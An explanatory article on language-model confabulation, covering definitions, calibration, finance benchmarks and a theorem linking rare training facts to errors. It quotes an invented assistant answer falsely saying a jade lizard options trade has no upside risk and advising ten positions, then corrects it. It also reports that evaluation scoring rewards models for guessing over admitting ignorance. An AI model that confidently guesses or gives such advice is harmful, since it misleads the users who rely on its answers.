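# Why language models confabulate specialised knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and how to judge such answers

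## What does it mean for a language model to confabulate?

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People consult assistants built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about medicine, law, tax, programming and finance. The answers tend to read as if written by someone who knows the subject, but some are false, and the false ones often have the same tone as the true ones. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Confabulation, a term they took from psychiatry, is a type of hallucination in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with invented detail.

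In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three assistants what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from.

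### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, put a token at about three quarters of an English word, so that 1,000 words take roughly 1,300 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next position. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

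P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given": each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures here are invented). Now suppose the text is "The village's first postmaster was a man called", and hardly anybody has written about the village. The model might give "John" 0.06, "William" 0.05 and "Thomas" 0.04. In both cases the software picks a name and shows it without its probability, so a reader who sees "William" isn't shown that its probability was only 0.05.

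Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a chatbot can draw at random from the tokens with the highest probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one, which gives its output some of the variety of human writing. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers.

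The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The text contains much knowledge up to a cutoff date, along with errors and outdated statements. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people rate its output, and reward it for results that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name.

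Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the final answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) recounts that some step-by-step reasoning already appears after ordinary pretraining, and that rewards for checkable answers strengthen it. The model generates these steps as it does any other text, predicting each token from the ones before it. Writing out the steps often helps with hard problems, but a false step early in the trace can affect everything after it. Sharpton and colleagues warn that fluent reasoning can start from a false premise and reach a wrong conclusion, and that readers may trust the answer more than they should because they can see the steps.

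A language model without tools cannot check its output against the world. Most assistants now add web search, document retrieval or the ability to run code, which partly solves this problem. But a model can still misread a page it retrieves, and code can compute the wrong thing without producing an error message.

### Two words and their several meanings

In language processing, "hallucination" once had the fairly narrow meaning of output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary with a claim that the article did not contain. After chatbots arrived, people began using the word for nearly every kind of false statement, and researchers have not agreed on a definition since. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible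 error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The "hallucination rates" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

Some technical senses of "confabulation" conflict. The broad sense is close to the one in psychiatry, where a patient with a damaged memory produces false details without recognising them as false or intending to deceive anyone. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommended the word for language models because of this similarity. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, exclude errors that a model repeats from its training text, and call the model misinformed in those cases. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*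 (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, does not make this exclusion. Its definition covers any false content that a system presents with confidence, as well as output that contradicts the prompt or the system's own earlier statements.

The narrow sense comes from work on detection. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draw). For example, when a model was asked for the molecular target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, with identical instructions each time, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*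 (Li and Du, 2026) also looks for incompatible answers to one question across repeated samples.

Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite way to Farquhar and colleagues. They call a confident error a "confabulation" only if the answer stays wrong under every paraphrase, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A model that gives a different wrong birthday each time confabulates by both definitions. If it alternates between the right date and a wrong one, it confabulates only by Farquhar's definition. A model that gives the same invented date every time does so only by Kim's.

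Whether an invention is stable affects how easily it can be caught. A program that asks a model the same question ten times and compares the answers has a good chance of catching an invention that changes from sample to sample, but it will miss one that comes out the same every time. Neither kind is rare. In tests of two small open models on factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that some rewording or change of settings recovered the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had got wrong. For another 36%, nothing they tried recovered it, and the models stayed confident throughout. A reader with only one answer cannot tell which kind of invention it is, so the broad sense of confabulation is more practical. Unless qualified, the term here means invented detail that fills a gap, whether or not the detail changes between samples.

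Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" have critics. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing, which is why Smith and colleagues wanted to replace the term. Pantsar and Fabry reply that "confabulation" is no better, because people confabulate about their own past and a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry reject that label too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) records another candidate, Mills and Angell's "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the reader rather than the machine. These objections to the metaphors are fair, but they do not change what any experiment counted, and both "hallucination" and "confabulation"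 are now too common to avoid.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

A wrong answer need not be an invention. The lines below, written for illustration, are all wrong in different ways.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up fact | "The Norwegian chemist Ingrid Solvang first boiled water on the summit of Everest in 1961." | There was no such chemist and no such event. |
| Real rule, failed condition | "Water boils at 100 °C, so soup on the summit of Everest will reach 100 °C." | The rule holds at sea-level pressure. On the summit water boils at about 70 °C. |
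| Slip in calculation | "Three hours at 250 metres an hour takes a climber 850 metres higher." | Three times 250 is 750. |
| Copied common error | "A climber loses most body heat through the head." | Many people believe this, and it is false. |

Only the example about the chemist is a confabulation in the broad sense. The error in the sentence about soup is hard to catch because the rule appears in any textbook, but the sentence leaves a necessary condition unstated. A reader can find the slip in the climber's height by redoing the calculation, without any research. Some slips come from how models process text. Kalai and colleagues point out that models are bad at counting the letters in a word because they represent text as tokens rather than letters. Asking again about body heat is unlikely to help, since a model that learned the error from many pages will tend to repeat it, and a careless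 web search may turn up the same pages.

Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group errors with such different causes together, and they don't try to detect copied misconceptions or systematic failures of reasoning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) makes similar divisions, calling invalid conclusions from valid premises "inferential errors" and repeated human misconceptions "truthfulness errors". In practice the categories overlap. de Boer and colleagues list multi-step reasoning tasks among the conditions under which models confabulate, and a long answer can easily contain all four kinds of error.

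None of the four is a lie. A liar says something they believe is false to make somebody else believe it. As Hicks and colleagues put it, lying takes some concern with the truth, if only to hide it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Even if they do, a false answer is not evidence of a lie without some further sign that the model represented the answer as false and produced it anyway, for instance because training had rewarded it. It is not enough that the same model gets the fact right on another occasion, because people also give wrong answers about things they know without lying. In one experiment, people who knew that it was Noah who took the animals on the ark still answered "two" when asked how many of each kind Moses took. Kim and colleagues took the name "semantic illusion" from this experiment.

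### Calibration and abstention

Since some errors are unavoidable, it matters whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster. Suppose she announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, her forecasts at that level are calibrated. If it rains on only 40, she is overconfident. Full calibration requires this match at every level, so it should also rain on about 10% of the days when she announces a 10% chance.

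A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a language model with no information about a person's birthday is calibrated if it gives each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. But if the software then picks a date and prints "14 March", the answer is almost certainly false, and the reader can't see how low its probability was. A model's internal probabilities can therefore be sound while its prose conveys far too much confidence.

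A model can avoid confabulating by abstaining, which means generating "I don't know" or asking for the missing information. Kim and colleagues count hedged answers ("I am not sure but maybe…") together with outright refusals, because both warn the reader. Abstention is useful only when the model abstains on the right questions, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement but is no help to the reader. If a model's confidence is calibrated, it can answer above some level of confidence and abstain below it. Where to set that level depends on how serious a mistake would be.

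A model that would otherwise give a confident wrong answer will sometimes express uncertainty if the prompt invites it to. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis after adding the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to their test conditions. The share of wrongly answered questions on which the models stayed confidently wrong under every condition fell from 36% to 4%, and the models expressed uncertainty on nearly all of the questions that made up the difference. So for most of these questions the models could have admitted ignorance, but the original prompt had not led them to. The share of errors that a rewording could correct stayed at a little over 60%.

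### Why fluent text can be false

A model learns style and facts from the same text, but it sees far more evidence of how experts write than of any particular detail. Every tax guide, court judgment and clinical review in the training text shows it experts' vocabulary, how they order an argument and where they usually put caveats. The date of an obscure ruling may appear only once. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns in other examples, as Kalai and colleagues note, but it can't work out the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* presents evidence that the probability of a piece of text affects how well models handle it, even in mechanical tasks such as reversing a list, where probability should be irrelevant.

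People can produce the same mismatch when asked to. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) had people write answers to questions they could not answer. One reply about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65, yet all its terms (contributions, distributions, adjusted gross income) came from financial regulation. Another wrongly explained GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows together so that they can be totalled, as a way of splitting a query into parallel parts, but followed the same template as a correct explanation.

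Such performances are fairly unusual among people outside an experiment. Someone who writes like a tax adviser has normally spent years learning about tax, so readers reasonably take the style as a sign of knowledge. That inference is much weaker for a language model, because style is among the easiest things for it to learn, and it writes in the same style whether or not it has learned the facts. For example, Sharpton and colleagues note that a model can generate the authors, title and journal of a paper that does not exist as smoothly as those of a real one. They add that models seem to hallucinate more often on obscure topics, though the evidence is still developing. Readers are also least likely to notice errors on those topics.

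## What can go wrong in an answer about a complex options strategy?

An explanation of an options strategy needs specialised vocabulary, some simple arithmetic and several conditions that short explanations tend to leave out. The jade lizard strategy shows how leaving out one condition can make the rest of the explanation wrong. The wrong answer quoted below is an invented example, not the output of a model.

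OCC, the clearing house for US options, defines an option in its *Primer* as a contract that gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price within a set time. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell, according to the Options Industry Council's *Options Basics*. The fixed price is called the strike, and the right ends at expiry. The buyer pays the seller a premium, and the seller must then trade at the strike if the buyer asks. A stock option usually covers 100 shares, but its premium is a price per share. In an example from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a call with a premium of $2.20 therefore costs $220.

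### A jade lizard with a missing condition

A jade lizard has three parts, or legs, with the same expiry. The trader sells a put, sells a call, and buys another call with a higher strike. The two calls form a call spread, whose width is the distance between their strikes. *Jade Lizard*, a guide from tastylive, a media company for options traders, recommends the strategy to people who expect a stock to stay level or rise a little.

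Suppose a stock trades at $100. A trader sells the 95 put for $2.00, sells the 105 call for $1.50 and buys the 110 call for $0.50. That leaves a credit of $3.00 per share. She has $95,000 in cash, would be content to own the stock at 95, and does not want to lose more than $1,000 if it rallies. She asks an assistant how many of these positions to open and what to do if the price climbs. The constructed answer reads:

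> This is a jade lizard, a short put combined with a short call spread. The long 110 call caps your exposure on the call side and the put premium adds a cushion, so the position has no upside risk. You can lose money only on the downside, where you break even at $92. Since a rally cannot hurt you, your $1,000 limit does not restrict the trade, and its size depends on the cash you would need to buy the shares at 95. With $95,000 you can open ten positions. If the stock moves above 110, you don't need to do anything except let the options expire and keep the credit.

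The name and the break-even price are right, and the 110 call does cap the loss on the call side. The error is the claim that there is no upside risk.

To find the profit at expiry, add up what each option is worth and what the trader received or paid for it. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Option Strategies via Large Language Models*, write this as a sum over the legs, with a plus sign for options bought and a minus sign for options sold. For this jade lizard, if S is the stock price at expiry, the sum comes to

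profit per share = 3 − max(95 − S, 0) − max(S − 105, 0) + max(S − 110, 0)

Here max(95 − S, 0) means 95 − S or zero, whichever is larger. The table leaves out fees.

| Stock price at expiry | Sold 95 put | Sold 105 call | Bought 110 call | Credit | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −15 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −12 |
| 92 | −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 95 to 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 108 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
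| 110 | 0 | −5 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| 120 | 0 | −15 | +10 | +3 | −2 |

Once the stock is above $110, the 110 call gains a dollar for each further dollar the trader loses on the 105 call, so the spread costs her $5 per share, the difference between the two strike prices. She received $3 per share, so her net loss is $2 per share, or $200 with one contract of each kind covering 100 shares.

At expiry, the profit above the higher call strike equals the credit minus the width, so a rally can't cause a loss only if the credit is at least as large as the width. In an example from tastylive, a trader collects a total of $1.00 on a spread $1.00 wide and at worst breaks even in a rally. The trader in the constructed example could also avoid a loss in a rally by buying a call with a strike closer to the one she sold. If the 107.5 call costs $0.90, her credit falls to $2.60 but the width falls to $2.50,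 and a rally past 107.5 leaves her with a profit of $0.10 per share.

Like the sentence about soup on Everest, the answer states a real rule whose condition fails. The mistake is easy to pick up from guides to the strategy. tastylive defines the jade lizard as a strategy meant to have no upside risk, then gives the condition on the credit. A summary that leaves out the condition is false. Another tastylive page, *Jade Lizard Option Strategy*, calls a credit above the width "preferred", which shows that some jade lizards do not meet the condition. *Jade lizard options strategy* (2026), a guide from the broker TradeStation, tells traders to compare the credit and the width themselves before they place the order.

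A worse published explanation, from Schaeffer's Investment Research (2022), describes a jade lizard as three puts, one at a higher strike and two at a lower one, and then states that it has no upside risk. The Options Industry Council's official introduction is also imprecise when it says that the seller of an option has unlimited potential loss. This is true for someone who sells a call without owning the shares or another call. But the seller of the 95 put can lose at most $95 per share, less the premium, because a stock cannot fall below zero.

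### How the mistake spreads to the rest of the advice

The advice on size follows correctly from the false statement. If the trader could not lose money in a rally, her $1,000 limit would be irrelevant and only her cash would matter. Buying 100 shares at 95 takes $9,500, so her $95,000 would cover ten positions. A reader who checks the division will find it correct and may trust the answer more as a result. But ten positions lose $2,000 if the stock finishes at 110 or higher, twice what she said she could accept, so her limit allows only five.

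The advice about a rally has the same flaw. Shortly before expiry, with the stock at 107, the trader could buy back the call spread for a little over $2 per share and keep nearly $1 of her credit, or almost $1,000 on ten positions. If she waits, as the answer recommends, and the stock rises to 110, she loses $2,000. Someone who believed a rally was harmless would see no reason to buy back the spread at 107.

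Follow-up questions can make things worse. Suppose she worries about a price fall and asks for a safer version. An assistant that still treats the upside as safe might suggest selling the 90 put for $1.00 instead of the 95 put. This lowers the downside break-even from 92 to 88, but it also cuts the credit to $2.00, so the loss in a rally grows from $2 to $3 per share, or $3,000 on ten positions.

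When a user points out a mistake, the model may not correct the conclusions that depended on it. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, describes reasoning failures by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity as they scored Spanish stocks each month from April 2025 to January 2026. In one case, a model corrected a company's return on equity in words but kept using the wrong figure. In another, it showed new calculations but repeated the final score from its previous answer. The paper gives no error rates but reports that such failures became less common over the ten months. If the trader's assistant admits that a rally can cost her money, she still needs to check whether it has changed its recommendation of ten positions.

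### A second missing condition: the dividend

The payoff table describes the position at expiry, but the usual options on US stocks are American-style, which means the owner can exercise them earlier. The seller must then trade at the strike price, which traders call early assignment. With calls, this often happens just before the ex-dividend date, the first day the stock trades without the coming dividend, because the owner must exercise before that date to receive the payment.

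*Don't Get Stuck Paying the Dividend on Your Short Trade*, from the options exchange Cboe, explains when it makes sense to exercise a call early. The call must be in the money, meaning that the stock is above the strike, and the dividend must be larger than the option's remaining time value. Time value is the option's price minus what the owner would gain by exercising now. Say the stock has risen to 112 on the day before the ex-dividend date, the dividend is $1.00, and the 105 call trades at $7.30. Exercising is worth $7.00, so the owner would give up $0.30 of time value to collect the $1.00 dividend.

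The trader who sold that call must now deliver shares she does not own and pay the $1 dividend. She can exercise her 110 call to obtain the shares, but she loses $5 by buying at 110 and selling at 105. After counting the dividend and the $3 she received at the start, she loses $3 per share even if the put later expires worthless. With the 107.5 call, the dividend turns a ten-cent gain into a 90-cent loss. TradeStation's guide correctly limits its claim, describing a sufficient credit as removing the upside risk "at expiration". The Options Industry Council's *Options Exercise* says that nobody can know for certain when an owner will exercise. Charles Schwab, the broker, advises traders to compare the coming dividend with the call's time value. They can then buy the call back before the ex-dividend date if the risk looks too high. A trader who followed the constructed answer's advice to do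 nothing would miss that chance.

The assistant could have avoided the first omission by arithmetic alone, because the question gave all the strikes and premiums. But the trader never mentioned a dividend, so to avoid the second omission, an assistant has to realise that the date and size of the next dividend matter, and then look them up or ask.

### Tests on options and trading

Some of the tests that follow measure skills needed to answer questions about jade lizards, and the results suggest that current models would do well on at least part of the task. None of the tests measures how often models make mistakes about jade lizards in particular.

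Models seem to be relatively good at payoff arithmetic. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on nine options tasks and scored their answers out of 100 on four aspects. The models averaged between 80 and 93 on maximum profit, maximum loss and break-even prices. These calculations expose the false claim about the upside, so many of the models could probably have found the error if a user had asked for the profit at 110. The averages were between 48 and 72 on risk management, which includes position size. They were lowest, between 18 and 53, on the "Greeks", which measure how an option's price responds to changes in the stock price, volatility and the time left. The models did poorly on these even though they had a pricing tool.

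Yuan and colleagues conclude that models understand the concepts but fail at computation. Their scores don't fully fit that division, because finding a break-even price is computation and choosing a hedge takes some judgement. The evidence is also thin, with only nine tasks and one run per model, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models they tested, are no longer current.

*Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, by the trading firm Optiver, reports a similar split between theory and practice. An Optiver trader gave language models the firm's exam for interns, on which the median intern scored 61%. The models did about as well as interns in many areas and were strong on theory and most of the mathematics. They made most of their errors in harder cases, such as setting prices around an election or a data release. In a simulation for traders with six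 months' experience, they did worse than Optiver's own staff. They often adjusted a price correctly after one piece of news, traded on it, and then failed to adjust again when more news arrived. They could also explain that a better-informed counterparty was dangerous and still trade with it at a loss. Optiver doesn't date the tests or name the models, so the results are weak evidence about any particular system now in use.

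The newer *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them trade options in a simulation built on market data from 2025. The median return was negative for every model, both in trades around company earnings and in options that expired the same day. These losses do not show that the models misunderstood options, since people who understand options well also lose money on them. In a longer task, the models used options to protect a shareholding or earn income from it. They mostly chose sensible strikes, but their returns still tended to be lower than those from simply holding the shares. TraderBench is small and older, but it more closely tests whether a model can explain a strategy correctly.

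### Tests on questions with something missing

The dividend belongs to a different line of research, on what models do when a question omits a fact that the answer depends on. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary premise, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from each of a set of exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese. Their abstract reports consistent drops in performance, but on the English questions all five general-purpose models became more accurate. GPT-5.1-mini rose from 81% to 89%. The researchers attribute this to models sometimes guessing a premise that happened to match the answer key. If so, a high score in this part of the test doesn't show that a model noticed the missing premise.

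Another part of RealFin, which is easier to interpret, replaced the correct option with "none of the above". The five general-purpose models chose it only 53% of the time on average (66% in English and 40% in Chinese). Otherwise they mostly chose an answer that the question did not support. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for financial reasoning, reached 81%. All of these models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are older than today's leading ones.

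*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) lets models ask questions before answering. One of its 173 items asks for Meta Platforms' operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. The five models tested on the full set were right at least 90% of the time when the researchers told them which meaning was intended. When the models had to find out by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, the best was right 28.9% of the time. The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the items, since they discarded any for which a model found the intended meaning unaided in two or more of ten attempts. Ordinary questions should therefore give models less trouble.

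The most recent evidence is more encouraging about the best models. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about Indian mutual funds in October 2026. One fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who went through a distributor, so "the fund's return" could mean either figure. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were given records with both figures clearly labelled, every answer that the researchers could score reliably noted the ambiguity. In a harder test, the models received only one figure, which was vaguely labelled and was not the one the user wanted. Seven of eight models gave wrong answers 69% to 90% of the time. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 of 126 answers, and most of its other answers noted the problem or included a clarifying question.

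Yadav and colleagues also gave models tools for looking up an investor's details and asked how much money a sale would bring in. The fund must withhold tax before paying an investor who lives outside India. GPT-4.1, an old model chosen because it had failed in earlier trials, could state the 30% withholding rate when asked for it. But in all ten runs it quoted the amount before tax, and it subtracted the tax only when explicitly asked for the after-tax amount. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the investor's status without prompting and were right in all 20 of their runs, which covered this case and one other. Older and newer models may differ in the same way on dividends. A model that can define early assignment may not mention it when asked only whether a rally could cost the investor money.

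## Why does learning to predict text produce errors about rarely documented things?

The false claim about the jade lizard broke a rule that a reader can check by arithmetic. Errors about facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, are easier to explain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

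The researchers then prove that pretraining pushes a model toward errors like these even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues published the same results in *Nature* in April 2026, in the paper that contains the PGGB example.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether given statements are true. It divides all plausible statements of some kind, such as all claims that a certain person has a certain birthday, into a valid set V and an error set E. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.

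For the judging task, which the authors call "Is-It-Valid", imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. An examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement and marks the statement valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of the test that this procedure gets wrong, then

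err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model whose probabilities poorly separate true statements from false ones must also generate false ones at a rate of about 2m or more. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ (delta) measures miscalibration as the gap between two shares: the share of the model's output to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, and the share of text from the training distribution to which it does.

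The procedure can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements, and the factor of 2 arises in both cases. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If it rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training distribution, they make up b/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about b to statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must go to errors.

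Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the examiner marks every date invalid. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the real one, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.9973. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

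### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites true sentences from its training text. The theorem allows for such models through δ. If a model always abstains, all its output lies above the threshold, while few of the answers in the training text are abstentions, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero.

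But pretraining should keep δ small. It minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text, which is high when a model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. One way to change this loss is to raise or lower the probabilities of all statements above the threshold together, adjusting the rest so that the total stays at 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss at the start of this adjustment. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment in one direction therefore reduces the loss, and a large network should be able to make such a crude adjustment.

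This is a much weaker kind of calibration than the weather forecaster's, since it only has to hold at one threshold. As some direct evidence for it, the preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

A model with a large δ can still make errors, though they are no longer guaranteed. A model that gives one wrong date with complete certainty is always wrong and also has a δ of 1.

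### Counting the facts that appear once

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing m. Kalai and colleagues work out m for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a million of them does not help predict the next.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, judging whether a given date is right is a coin toss. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues reason that the missing answer had no influence on training, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training finished. On such facts m averages one half, and 2m is 1. The error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions whose answers are missing from the training text.

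Alan Turing found a way to estimate that share, even though it concerns what is absent, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. As an example, a toy corpus has ten mentions of birthdays: four of Ada's, three of Ben's, and one each of Carla's, Dev's and Elif's. If we remove each mention in turn and check whether the person still appears in the other nine, Ada and Ben always do, but Carla, Dev and Elif do not. Three of the ten mentions are therefore of somebody who appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the next mention will be of somebody new with probability 3/10.

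Suppose fact i has probability pᵢ of appearing in each of N independent draws. The singleton rate is the share of draws whose fact occurs exactly once, and its expected value is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all facts. The expected probability that the next draw is a new fact is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. These two sums differ by at most 1/N.

A calibrated model trained on the toy corpus would therefore generate birthdays for people missing from the corpus about 30% of the time, and those dates would nearly always be wrong. It need not make errors about Carla, Dev or Elif, because it can memorise their birthdays. The number of people who appear once in the corpus indicates how many others are missing from it.

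The exact theorem for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 counts the valid responses to a question, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for the chance that a finite sample is unrepresentative. In the toy corpus this term is 15.4, so the bound is far below zero and uninformative. The figure of 0.3 is only the Good–Turing estimate.

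The theorem becomes useful with more data. Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are singletons, which is the authors' own illustration, that each question has 364 wrong dates, and that N is 100 million. Then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

At the same singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only once there are about 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. With these numbers its error rate is at most about 0.20, so calibration alone does not force a model's error rate much above the bound. Country capitals, by contrast, all appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

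### What the theorem leaves open

The result concerns pretrained models, so the figure of 0.18 is not a prediction for ChatGPT or Claude, which have had post-training and can often search the web. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. In practice, post-training has not eliminated guessing, largely because of how developers score answers.

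The authors' proof applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, whether or not it works token by token. They don't think writing one token at a time causes these errors, although a model that has already produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something. They point out that people also speak one word at a time.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions resemble those in training. The authors expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts are random, which tends to overstate errors because an informed guess is often better than chance. For example, a surname is some evidence of where a person comes from.

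### Evidence that frequency matters

Researchers had found a link between frequency and accuracy before a theorem explained it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimate that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models' memories were reliable only for popular subjects.

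*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding with models whose training data are public, so the frequencies can be counted instead of guessed. In all of them, accuracy rose with how often the subject appeared in the training data and with how often the particular name used in the question appeared. For one model, Pythia-12B, the subject's overall frequency predicted accuracy better than the name's frequency did.

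Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, on which the OpenAlex database lists about 1.2 million works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, on which it lists 32. A program compared the references with several databases, and the researchers combined accuracy and relevance into a score from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting curve was

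score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. On this curve, ten times as many parameters raise the score about as much as 1,600 times as many works. Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, topic for another 18%, and everything else, including the quality of the training data, for the remaining 40%.

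The number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure of how often a model saw it in training. A topic with 32 works also has far fewer right answers, so naming ten of them would be harder even for a model that had seen each one often. The study's citation counts avoid this problem. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right were mostly to famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which also recalled less famous papers.

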